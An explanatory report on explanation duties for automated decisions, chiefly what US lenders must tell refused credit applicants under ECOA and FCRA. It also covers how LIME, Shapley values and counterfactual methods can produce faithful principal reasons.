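# Explanation duties for automated decisions in credit, healthcare and criminal justice, and whether model-agnostic explanations can meet them

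## What the law wants explained and what explanation methods produce

Banks, health insurers, hospitals, police forces and courts use statistical models to estimate, for example, whether a borrower will default, whether a scan shows a tumour, or whether a defendant will offend again. Various laws impose an explanation duty, which requires the organisation using such a model to tell someone the reasons or basis for a decision. Some of these duties predate current models by decades. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, when a scoring system typically gave points for each fact on the application form and added them up.

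Newer models are much harder to interpret. A common response is the model-agnostic explanation, which relies only on how a model's output responds to its inputs. Software changes the inputs, records the outputs and summarises the pattern. This method therefore works equally well on a points table, a neural network or a vendor's product whose code the user has never seen. Whether the summary meets a legal duty depends first on what the duty requires to be explained.

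### What a duty may cover

Some explanation duties concern the rule that a system follows. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Other duties concern the output in one case. A US lender must give an applicant the specific reasons for a refusal but need not set out its scoring rules. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) call these logic-based and outcome-based explanation, and they warn against mistaking one for the other. People readily infer a general rule from the reasons given in a single case, but a complex model may decide a similar-looking case on quite different grounds.

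Explaining a system's output is different from explaining the part it played in a human's decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes, provides for an explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. If a loan officer is given a risk score, reads the file and refuses the loan, even an exact explanation of the score doesn't show whether the officer followed it, discounted it or never looked at it.

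Finally, a law may require evidence that the system works. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) explains that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document design, logic and performance, and to write instructions that state what the system can and cannot do. The test results needed to document performance are not about any particular person and cannot be obtained by analysing a single output.

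### Who receives the explanation, and for what purpose

The recipient of an explanation may be a refused applicant, a patient, a clinician, a defendant, a judge or a supervisory authority, and each wants to know different things. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts the builder of a system, who asks whether it works as intended and complies with equality law, with the person it affects, who asks "Am I being treated fairly?" and what to do differently next time. In criminal sentencing, the main reader of a risk score is the judge. Deeks (2019), in *Judicial Demand for Explainable AI*, lists judges' motives for wanting the score explained, including the need to give reasons for the sentence and the worry about reversal on appeal. A defendant wants an explanation that helps challenge the score. A clinician needs to know whether an output rests on medically relevant evidence in order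 to decide how far to rely on it, while the patient has to decide whether to accept the treatment.

Explanation duties serve several purposes. Selbst and Barocas trace two purposes of the US credit notice to a 1976 Senate report. The notice was meant to teach applicants where their credit status fell short, and to reduce discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions. It can also help applicants spot errors in their credit files. In practice, a notice can serve some of these aims better than others. A notice to one applicant does not show how often other groups are refused, so it does little to expose a model that disadvantages a group without anyone intending it.

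People who want advice also need different information from people who want to challenge a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestability. A person seeking recourse accepts the decision as correct and looks for steps to a better result, while a person contesting it maintains that it was wrong and wants it reversed. "Raise your income" is useful advice for recourse, but it doesn't help an applicant who would have repaid the loan on her present income and wants the refusal reversed.

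### Scores, thresholds and log-odds

Most of these models return a numerical score, which in lending is often an estimated probability *p* that the applicant will default. The decision maker compares the score with a threshold *τ*, and a lender refuses the loan when *p* is greater than *τ*. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that setting the threshold means accepting a certain risk of wrong decisions, which is an ethical choice for the decision maker. Raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.25 would change a refusal into an approval for an applicant with a score of 0.21, but an explanation of the score alone would stay the same.

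Analysts often convert the probability to log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0; 0.2 gives about −1.39 and 0.8 gives 1.39. Logistic regression, a long-established type of scoring model, adds up its contributions on this scale. The same change in probability produces a larger change in log-odds near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.20 to the log-odds, but going from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.75. The ranking of reasons for the same model can therefore depend on the scale, so anyone reporting contributions should say which one they used.

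### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It gives up on describing the whole model and fits a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case:

1. Describe the case as a list of components that a person can read and that are either present or absent, such as words in a text or symptoms in a record.
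2. Create a large number of variants (the paper gives timings for 5,000) by switching off random selections of components.
3. Run the original model on every variant and record its output.
4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original case.
5. Select a small number *K* of components and fit a linear model to the weighted outputs.

The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

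$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the original model, *x* the case, *z* a variant and *z′* its description as a list of components on or off. The weight π<sub>x</sub>(*z*) shrinks as *z* moves away from *x*, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, which here rules out any *g* with more than *K* components. In the authors' illustration a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it.

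The method has exposed bad models. One classifier sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. However, the analyst has to choose *K*, the width of the neighbourhood and what "switched off" means. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model's output curves sharply even close to the case, no straight-line fit will be accurate, and they suggested reporting the estimated quality of the fit along with the result. They also thought the method fairly robust to noise from the random sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats that sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

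### The Shapley value: dividing up a difference

A feature attribution assigns each input a number for its contribution to one output. The Shapley value does this with a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a shared cost among players. Here the inputs are the players, and the rule divides the difference between the person's score and a reference score, such as that of a typical approved applicant.

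Start with the reference profile. Switch its inputs one at a time to the person's values and note how much the score moves at each switch. Where inputs interact, the movement depends on the order, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average. In symbols, the Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

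*N* is the set of all inputs and *n* is their number. *S* is any set of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is its size. *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the person's values and all others have the reference's values. The square bracket is therefore the change in score from switching *i* to the person's value after the inputs in *S* have been switched. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With three inputs there are six orders, and the fraction is 1/3 when *S* is empty, 1/6 when it has one member and 1/3 when it has two. The values for all inputs add up to the difference between the person's score and the reference's score.

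In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP family of methods on this formula. They proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only the Shapley value meets a short list of reasonable conditions. They also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one replaces its closeness weights with a particular alternative. This result matters for computation because the number of sets doubles with every added input, so practical tools have to approximate.

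The uniqueness proof is weaker support than it looks, because it applies only once someone has fixed *v*, that is, has decided what stands in for an input that is "not yet switched". Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that published versions do this differently and produce very different numbers. The definition above uses a fixed reference, while Lundberg and Lee's averages the model's output over cases that share the values already known. When Sundararajan and Najmi applied the averaging version to a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten inputs, all seven received non-zero attributions. With a fixed reference they received zero. The difference is serious for a legal notice, because one based on the averaging version could list as a reason an input the model never used.

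### The counterfactual explanation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to differ in the input for the result to change. Their example is an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered input *c* that minimises

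$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(c)-t\bigr)^2+d(x,c)$$

where *t* is the desired score, *d* measures the distance between the real input *x* and the altered one, and the program raises λ until the output is close enough to *t*. For *d* the paper suggests adding up the absolute changes in all inputs, after dividing each by how much that input typically varies in the population. This tends to leave most inputs alone and change a few, which makes for a short message.

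A counterfactual explanation does not quantify how much each input contributed to the decision. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same person, and the chosen distance measure determines which one the method returns first.

### Post hoc and interpretable, faithful and plausible

All these methods are post hoc, meaning that they add a second, simpler account to a model that stays just as complex. An interpretable model is simple enough for its own structure to serve as the explanation. A short points table is interpretable in this sense, but a linear model with hundreds of active inputs probably isn't, even though each weight can be inspected. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call post hoc accounts "fool's gold" for legislators who want transparency. They would rather policymakers chose openly between an interpretable model and an opaque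 one that may be more accurate.

Their distrust is about faithfulness, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. An unfaithful explanation can still be plausible, meaning that it sounds right to the reader. For example, a lender could cite an innocuous reason, and the applicant could believe it, when a protected characteristic such as race had driven the score.

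An explanation can be plausible even when it is wrong, as Selbst and Barocas found. Ribeiro and colleagues had used LIME on a model that distinguished wolves from huskies, and discovered that it relied on snow in the background of the photographs. While writing about this, Selbst and Barocas disagreed over which animal stood in the snow until they looked it up. They concluded that the story would have convinced them equally well if the animals had been swapped.

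### Describing a model does not justify it

Even a perfectly faithful explanation does not settle whether the basis of a decision is acceptable, the question Selbst and Barocas care about most. They call a model inscrutable if its rules are too many and too entangled to follow, and nonintuitive if its rules are clear but nobody can say why they should hold. Explanation methods address inscrutability. Legal scrutiny usually also covers whether the basis of the decision is acceptable, and people use intuition to judge that from the explanation.

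Intuition is sometimes enough to judge whether a pattern in a model makes sense. A model for pneumonia patients had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors could see that this was wrong as a guide to treatment, and could work out the cause: asthmatics watched their breathing, came to hospital earlier and got more intensive care. Selbst and Barocas contrast this with a hypothetical link between skin cancer and the risk of death from pneumonia. That link might be an accident of the data or a real pattern that no one understands, and the explanation alone would not show which. Such cases are to be expected, because machine learning is useful for finding patterns that people would have missed. For these cases, Selbst and Barocas suggest consulting records of how the developers built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under.

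The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whom they quote, is more favourable to explanation. She argues that without it, no debate about whether a model's grounds are acceptable can begin. That seems right and is compatible with their argument. Freiesleben and colleagues are more sceptical about what intuition can achieve for an individual. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. The applicant then has good grounds to think the model errs somewhere near her case, but the decision to refuse her may still be correct. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) proposes that lenders supply the missing justification directly, as an argument from the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, in a form that both the applicant and a supervisory body can follow.

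### Four checks

Four questions can be put to any explanation that someone offers in answer to a legal duty.

1. Does it address what the duty asks? A list of Shapley values describes one output. It may answer a duty to give reasons for a score, and it cannot answer a duty to describe the part the score played in an official's decision.
2. Is it faithful? Someone has to compare it with the model's actual behaviour, since neither the recipient's satisfaction nor the reputation of the method is evidence on this point.
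3. Is it stable? Rerunning the method, or changing an input trivially, should leave the explanation much as it was. Stability does not imply faithfulness: a lender that told everyone "insufficient income" would have perfectly stable explanations.
4. Can its recipient use it for the purpose the duty serves? Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe an applicant who learns what bank balance would have got her the loan and plans to save for two years. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and that saving more than the stated sum cannot hurt. With some models both assumptions are false, and nothing in the explanation would tell her so.

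## What a US lender must tell a refused applicant

Two federal statutes govern what a US lender must tell an applicant it refuses. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending, requires the lender to give its reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which covers the use of credit reports, requires the lender to identify the agency that supplied a report and disclose any credit score the lender used. With a complex model, the ECOA duty is harder to meet than the FCRA duty because the lender has to work out the reasons itself.

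Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements ECOA, contains the rules on notices. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the principal federal regulator of consumer finance, publishes an official interpretation of that section, *Comment for 1002.9*, which answers many of the practical questions a lender will face.

### When a notice is due

A lender must give an adverse action notice when it refuses credit, closes a customer's account or worsens the terms. Form C-1, a CFPB sample notice, is headed "Statement of Credit Denial, Termination or Change". The notice doesn't have to contain the words "adverse action".

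Once a lender has all the information it normally considers, the application is complete and the lender has 30 days to announce its decision. It may send its reasons straight away, or tell the applicant that she has a right to request them. If she does, it has 30 days to supply them. A lender that waits for requests should keep the applicant's data and the exact version of the model, or it may be unable to reconstruct its reasons weeks later.

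An informal enquiry can become an application. If a consumer asks what she could borrow, and the lender tells her the likely amounts and rates and how to apply, the lender may treat this as an enquiry and need not give notice. If it evaluates her information and tells her it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy, it has denied an application and must give notice. An online tool that returns an instant "no" could trigger the same duty.

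A lender may give "application incomplete" as its reason only when it has too little data to decide. If it has enough, it must treat the refusal as a decision on the merits and may not cite the missing information. Many machine-learning models, however, accept blank fields and return a score anyway. Suppose an applicant leaves out her length of employment, and a feature attribution shows that the blank lowered her score more than anything else. The lender may not give "missing information" as the reason, but it also may not hide what lowered her score. The best option may be to name the field, "length of employment".

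When an application goes to several lenders at once, one company may send a single notice for all of them, but if the notice gives reasons, it must make clear which belong to which lender. A lender is not liable for the sender's mistakes if it supplied the necessary information accurately and on time and has reasonable procedures to prevent violations. This protection would not cover a lender that passed on wrong reasons from its own model.

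The duty is looser for larger businesses and firms seeking trade credit. The lender may tell them its decision orally, within a "reasonable time".

### What counts as a reason

The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, guidance from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the part of the regulation that says a lender may not just cite its internal standards or policies, or just tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Even if the lender refused her because her score put her estimated risk above the threshold, the notice must give the facts that produced the score.

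The reasons a lender gives must, in the CFPB's words, "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues conclude from the regulatory text and the purposes of the legislation that the reasons must be faithful to the model. This is hard to dispute, since a lender that listed an input its model never used would be in breach even if its letter looked sensible.

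The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB gives the example of "age of automobile". This matters more with machine learning, which often picks up patterns that Selbst and Barocas call nonintuitive. The lender cannot replace an odd factor with a more plausible one, but it doesn't have to justify the odd factor. An applicant may therefore learn what counted against her and still not know why it should.

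Regulation B does not specify how many reasons a lender must give, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender uses a small points table, four reasons will usually cover most of what lowered the score. In a model with hundreds of inputs, the effect may be divided among many of them. Suppose each of the ten largest contributions makes up about a twentieth of the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score. Four reasons would then account for about a fifth of the gap, and the fifth-largest factor would matter almost as much as the fourth. The official interpretation gives no cut-off for "principal", so it is unclear whether a notice listing only four reasons has left out a principal one.

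The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A feature attribution contains more than the notice requires, because it gives each factor a size and a sign, while the notice only has to identify the top few factors correctly. The applicant doesn't learn from the notice how much longer she would have had to live at her address, and with a less familiar factor she may not be able to tell whether her figure was too high or too low.

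### How to choose the reasons

The CFPB does not require any one method for picking reasons from a credit scoring system. It describes two that are acceptable, and both compare the applicant with other people, factor by factor:

- Take the applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and work out their average score on each factor. The reasons are the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages.
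- Do the same with the averages for all applicants.

People who barely passed may differ a good deal from applicants in general, so comparing a refused applicant with each group can produce different reasons. The CFPB accepts either set, so the law gives the lender some choice over which group to compare against, and therefore over which reasons the applicant reads.

Any other method is also acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either example. SHAP and other model-agnostic methods could qualify under this rule, but similarity is hard to show when the model is a neural network. Both examples assume that every factor has its own score, as in a points table, and a neural network has no such scores. A lender using one has to compute substitute scores before it can apply either example, so it has no independent result to compare them with. The CFPB also doesn't specify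 how similar the results must be. A lender is probably safer arguing that its method meets the general requirement to describe accurately the factors that the model scored.

Many lenders combine a model with human review or with fixed rules. The notice must then draw its reasons from whichever part of the process led to the refusal:

| How the refusal came about | Where the reasons must come from |
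|---|---|
| The applicant failed the scoring stage | The factors that the model scored |
| She passed the scoring stage, and a reviewer then refused her | The factors that the reviewer considered, even if the model had scored them too |
| Her score fell in a grey band, and a reviewer then refused her | Both the model and the review |
| A rule required automatic refusal, for example after a bankruptcy | The specific factor that triggered the rule |

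Software that computes Shapley values for every refused applicant will give some of them the wrong reasons. If an applicant passed the scoring stage but a loan officer refused her because of doubts about her employer's prospects, the software will still list factors from the scoring model. The lender has to record which stage decided each case and what the reviewer relied on, because that information can't be recovered later by analyzing the model.

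### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds

The FCRA duty applies when a lender bases a refusal wholly or partly on information from outside its own files and the application, typically a credit report. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022* sets out what the notice must contain. It must give the name, address and telephone number of the agency that supplied the report. It must tell the applicant that she can get a free copy if she asks within 60 days and can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. It must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it, so she depends on the lender for those reasons.

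If the lender used a credit score in its decision, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or up to five if one is the number of recent inquiries (requests to see the applicant's credit report).

Key factors resemble the principal reasons that ECOA requires, but the CFPB warns that disclosing them does not satisfy the ECOA duty. Key factors explain the credit score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision. Suppose an applicant's credit score is middling because her card balances are high, which makes those balances the key factor. The lender's model combines that score with her income and the size of the loan, and the lender refuses her mainly because the loan is too large for her income. If the lender listed her card balances as the principal reason too, she might spend a year paying them off and be refused again because the loan is still too large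 for her income.

If a lender refuses an applicant because her credit report showed late payments, the notice must name the late payments, not just disclose that the lender consulted a report. She can then look for them in her free copy of the report and dispute them if they are not hers. Together, the statutes give her a practical way to correct wrong data, but they help less if the data are right and her complaint is about the model.

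### The withdrawn circulars

Until May 2025 the CFPB had two published statements on how the ECOA duty applies to complex models. It issued the first, Circular 2022-03, in May 2022. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the circular means that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons.

The other, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), says that lenders using AI may not tick the nearest box on the sample forms' checklist of reasons when none of the listed reasons is accurate. The checklist includes entries such as "Insufficient number of credit references provided", which suit a traditional application form. It may have no entry for other factors a model uses, such as the timing of deposits into a bank account.

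The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, the day the agency withdrew 67 documents. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawals are not necessarily final, because the CFPB is still reviewing which documents to keep.

The withdrawal did not make an unexplainable model lawful. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes circulars as general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on outside parties, so withdrawing them removed no duty. Their main conclusions also follow from texts that remain in place. If a notice must accurately describe the factors actually scored, a lender that can't identify those factors can't write a lawful notice. Nor can a lender tick a box that misstates its reasons if the notice must disclose the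 actual ones.

The regulator has withdrawn its public commitment to read the rules this way and its advice to other enforcers to do the same. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that also litigates, argues that the withdrawn documents still have some value in court and tells consumer lawyers how to keep using them (NCLC, 2025). A judge may still find the reasoning persuasive, but a lender will point out that the agency withdrew it.

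### The 2026 amendments

The CFPB amended Regulation B on 22 April 2026. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists three changes, none of which concerns notices. The agency narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and removed the "effects test". Under that test, a lending practice with a discriminatory effect could break the law even if the lender did not intend it, unless the lender could justify the practice. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* dates the test's wording in the regulation to 1977. The CFPB now says that ECOA covers only intentional discrimination.

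The notice duty is unchanged, but a notice may now be less useful to some applicants. One purpose of giving reasons was to reduce discrimination. Suppose many refused applicants compare letters and find that the same factor, such as length of residence, appears often and works mainly against one ethnic group. Before the amendment, they could have used that finding to start a claim under the effects test. Now they would have to show that the lender meant to discriminate, and a list of factors is weak evidence of intent.

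A separate rule of 1 May 2026 reduced the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, dropping the reasons for refusals among other items. Outsiders will therefore have less data for checking whether lenders' stated reasons form a suspicious pattern.

The April amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, and two groups of plaintiffs are suing to overturn them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will run until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a second suit in October. NCLC, which is helping to represent them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

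### Who enforces the duty

The CFPB shares enforcement of federal consumer finance law with many others, including state attorneys general and state regulators, according to its page on circulars. Among federal agencies, only the banking and credit union supervisors can enforce that law against banks and credit unions with assets of $10 billion or less. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission enforce some of the statutes, and a refused applicant can also sue the lender under ECOA.

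This spread of enforcers matters because the CFPB's future is uncertain. Its employees' union and other plaintiffs have been fighting attempts to shut it down, and a preliminary injunction is in place. In July 2026 the court put off deciding whether to change or lift that injunction until 60 days after the Senate confirms a new director or 3 January 2027, whichever comes first, according to Orrick's *District court grants partial stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation pending director confirmation* (2026). A lender that expects little trouble from the CFPB can still face action from the other enforcers, who never needed the circulars to apply the regulation.

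States can add their own duties. Colorado's SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and lenders there will have to check their notices against both it and the federal rules.

The two pending lawsuits over Regulation B concern discrimination, discouragement and special credit programmes. Neither is about whether reasons computed with SHAP or LIME are accurate enough for an adverse action notice.

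## Computing the main reasons for a credit refusal

When a model refuses someone credit, the lender has one score and needs a few reasons. It can get from one to the other in six steps:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as "late payments".
2. Choose a reference, meaning the person or group with whom to compare the applicant.
3. Compute how much each factor contributed to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score.
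4. Rank the factors that counted against the applicant.
5. Keep the largest few, usually no more than four.
6. Put each of them into words.

Every step involves a choice, so two lenders with the same model could give the same applicant different reasons. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation clearly defines a principal reason.

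### A scorecard that only adds

The traditional points table, or scorecard, is the easiest case because the score is a plain sum:

$$s(x)=g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_m(x_m)$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the applicant's value on factor *i*, and *g*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the number of points it earns. More points mean lower risk.

In a Shapley calculation, switching factor *i* from a reference person *r*'s value to the applicant's changes only one term of the sum, so the total moves by *g*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − *g*<sub>i</sub>(*r*<sub>i</sub>), no matter which factors came before it. Every order gives the same number, and so does the average over all orders. If the reference is a group *R* instead of one person, average over its members as well:

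$$\phi_i=g_i(x_i)-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}g_i(r_i)$$

The last term is the group's average score on factor *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the negative of the applicant's shortfall on that factor. The two example methods in the CFPB's interpretation rank factors by this shortfall. *R* is the set of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark in the first method and all applicants in the second.

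A lender with an additive model therefore has a strong legal basis for using Shapley values, because computing them with either group gives the same results as an accepted method. The same is true of a logistic regression without interactions, where each input's coefficient times its value replaces the points.

The lender has to average the points that applicants earned, rather than look up the points for an applicant with average characteristics. Suppose two applicants have credit files that are 2 and 20 years old, which earn 10 and 50 points. The average of their points is 30, but the average age of their files is 11 years, and the table might give 45 points for that age.

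The choice of group can reverse the order of the reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 163:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 46 | 55 | 9 | 68 | 22 |
| Credit utilisation | 30 | 40 | 10 | 47 | 17 |
| Length of credit history | 31 | 48 | 17 | 45 | 14 |
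| Recent inquiries | 30 | 33 | 3 | 32 | 2 |
| Debt relative to income | 26 | 27 | 1 | 30 | 4 |
| Total | 163 | 203 | 40 | 222 | 59 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant's main problem is a short credit history, followed by utilisation (the share of her credit limits that she is using) and payment history. Compared with all applicants, the same three factors are in the opposite order. People who barely passed had payment records nearly as poor as hers, while applicants in general paid more reliably. The CFPB accepts a four-reason notice based on either comparison. Both notices would contain these three factors, but the fourth would be recent inquiries in one and debt relative to income in the other.

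The second method can also fail to produce any reasons. Under either method, the shortfalls add up to the comparison group's average total minus the applicant's total. The first method always finds at least one shortfall, because everyone in its comparison group scored at or above the pass mark and the refused applicant scored below it. But if a lender refuses most of its applicants, the average applicant may fail too. A refused applicant could then score above average on every factor and have no shortfalls under the second method.

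### Baseline Shapley for models with interactions

In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the values of others. The simple subtraction no longer works, because the size of each change depends on which factors the lender has already switched. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) proposed using Baseline Shapley, the version of the Shapley value with a fixed reference profile. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which, according to Shanklin and colleagues, later filed a patent application for the procedure.

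Nair and colleagues work with the log-odds of default, so a positive contribution counts against the applicant. With two factors, the contribution of the first is

$$E_1=\tfrac12\bigl[f(D_1,D_2)-f(A_1,D_2)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f(D_1,A_2)-f(A_1,A_2)\bigr]$$

where *f* is the log-odds, *D* stands for the declined applicant's values and *A* for those of an approved reference. The first bracket is the effect of switching factor 1 when factor 2 has the applicant's value, and the second is its effect when factor 2 has the reference's value. Suppose the reference has log-odds of −4. Switching only factor 1 gives −3.5, switching only factor 2 gives −3, and switching both gives −1. Factor 1 then contributes (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, and factor 2 contributes (2.5 + 1)/2 = 1.75. Together they account for the whole difference of 3.

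With *m* factors, the lender has to run the model on 2<sup>*m*</sup> mixtures of the two profiles. Nair and colleagues consider this practical for up to about 20 factors, or about a million runs. If the model contains only pairwise interactions, the lender can treat each pair of factors separately, so ten factors need 180 runs instead of 1,024.

They decided against LIME because its straight-line fit may be badly wrong for an approved applicant whose record is very different from the refused applicant's. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide for consumer lenders, also rejects an older shortcut for notices, in which a lender trained a second, linear model to imitate the first and explained the second instead. It concludes that the second model can't accurately measure how much each input mattered in the first.

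### Grouping inputs before the calculation

Nair and colleagues demonstrated their procedure on 50,000 simulated credit card customers. They trained a neural network on ten predictors and constrained it so that, for instance, more overdue accounts could never lower the predicted risk. The threshold was a default probability of 0.25.

One refused applicant had a predicted probability of 0.858. The four largest contributions came from the number of accounts 30 days overdue (1.85), the total amount overdue (1.71), the age of the oldest account (1.57) and the number of accounts 60 days overdue (0.98). A notice listing these four reasons would mention late payment three times. Nair and colleagues grouped the ten predictors into five factors and repeated the calculation. Late payment now contributed 4.48 and the age of the oldest account 1.79, and nothing else counted against the applicant.

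Grouping also keeps the calculation realistic. Mixing two people's values can produce a combination absent from the training data, and the model's output for it may be unreliable. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, always switch a card holder's balance, limit and utilisation together. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of the three would create a record that nobody could have.

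The lender should group the inputs before computing contributions. In *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, the online lender Upstart says it does the reverse, computing a SHAP value for every input and then aggregating the values of similar inputs. But Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its members' values. Suppose two measures of late payment and one of utilisation add 3 log-odds, but only when all three are adverse. If the lender computes values input by input, each measure gets 1, so late payment gets 2 in total and utilisation gets 1. If it groups the inputs first, late payment and utilisation get 1.5 each. A third factor contributing 1.7 would then rank above late payment instead of below it.

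The difference between adding up separate contributions and computing them as a group may often be small. For another applicant in the Wells Fargo example, two counts of credit inquiries contributed 1.20 when computed separately and added, and 1.17 when computed as a group. A lender can check how much the choice matters for its own model by running both versions on a sample of refusals.

How a lender groups factors also affects which ones appear in the notice. If it split late payment into ten factors, none of them might be large enough to list. If it merged everything in the credit report into "credit history", the reason would be too vague to meet the duty. CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which contains the sample notices, gives one example of how finely to divide factors. A lender that treats bank references and other credit references as distinct factors should disclose them separately.

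### When two factors act together

Averaging over orders splits the effect of an interaction among the factors involved, which can hide what would help an applicant most. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, an applicant has a short credit history and high utilisation, which together raise the log-odds of default by 4 but have no effect alone. A delinquency (a seriously late payment) adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

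Of the two interacting factors, the first one the lender switches adds nothing and the second adds the full 4. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 2. A two-reason notice would therefore name the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If a credit reporting agency had got that figure wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Suppose her score is 3.5 log-odds above the threshold. Removing only the delinquency or only the inquiries would leave her refused, while correcting either interacting factor would get her approved.

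A four-reason notice would name all four factors, so she would know to check her utilisation. But it would still list utilisation below two less useful factors, and it wouldn't tell her that correcting either factor in the pair is enough. A longer list also helps only when few other factors rank highly. If two other factors had added 2.2 each, they would have taken third and fourth place, and the notice would have omitted both factors in the pair.

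The lender could instead rank each factor by how much the score would improve if that factor alone took the reference's value. Shanklin and colleagues show that this fails in the opposite case, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is adverse. If both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking gives both of them zero. With a penalty of 4, it would leave out the largest single source of the applicant's risk. The two cases compare as follows:

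| When the model adds 4 log-odds | Shapley value of each factor | Improvement from correcting one | Improvement from correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if both factors are adverse | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| If either factor is adverse | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The two applicants have identical Shapley values, although one needs to correct a single factor and the other needs to correct both. A lender can tell the cases apart if it also computes the improvement from correcting each factor alone. It could then name the combination in the notice, for example "high use of available credit together with a short credit history". The CFPB's interpretation doesn't require that much detail, but doesn't rule it out.

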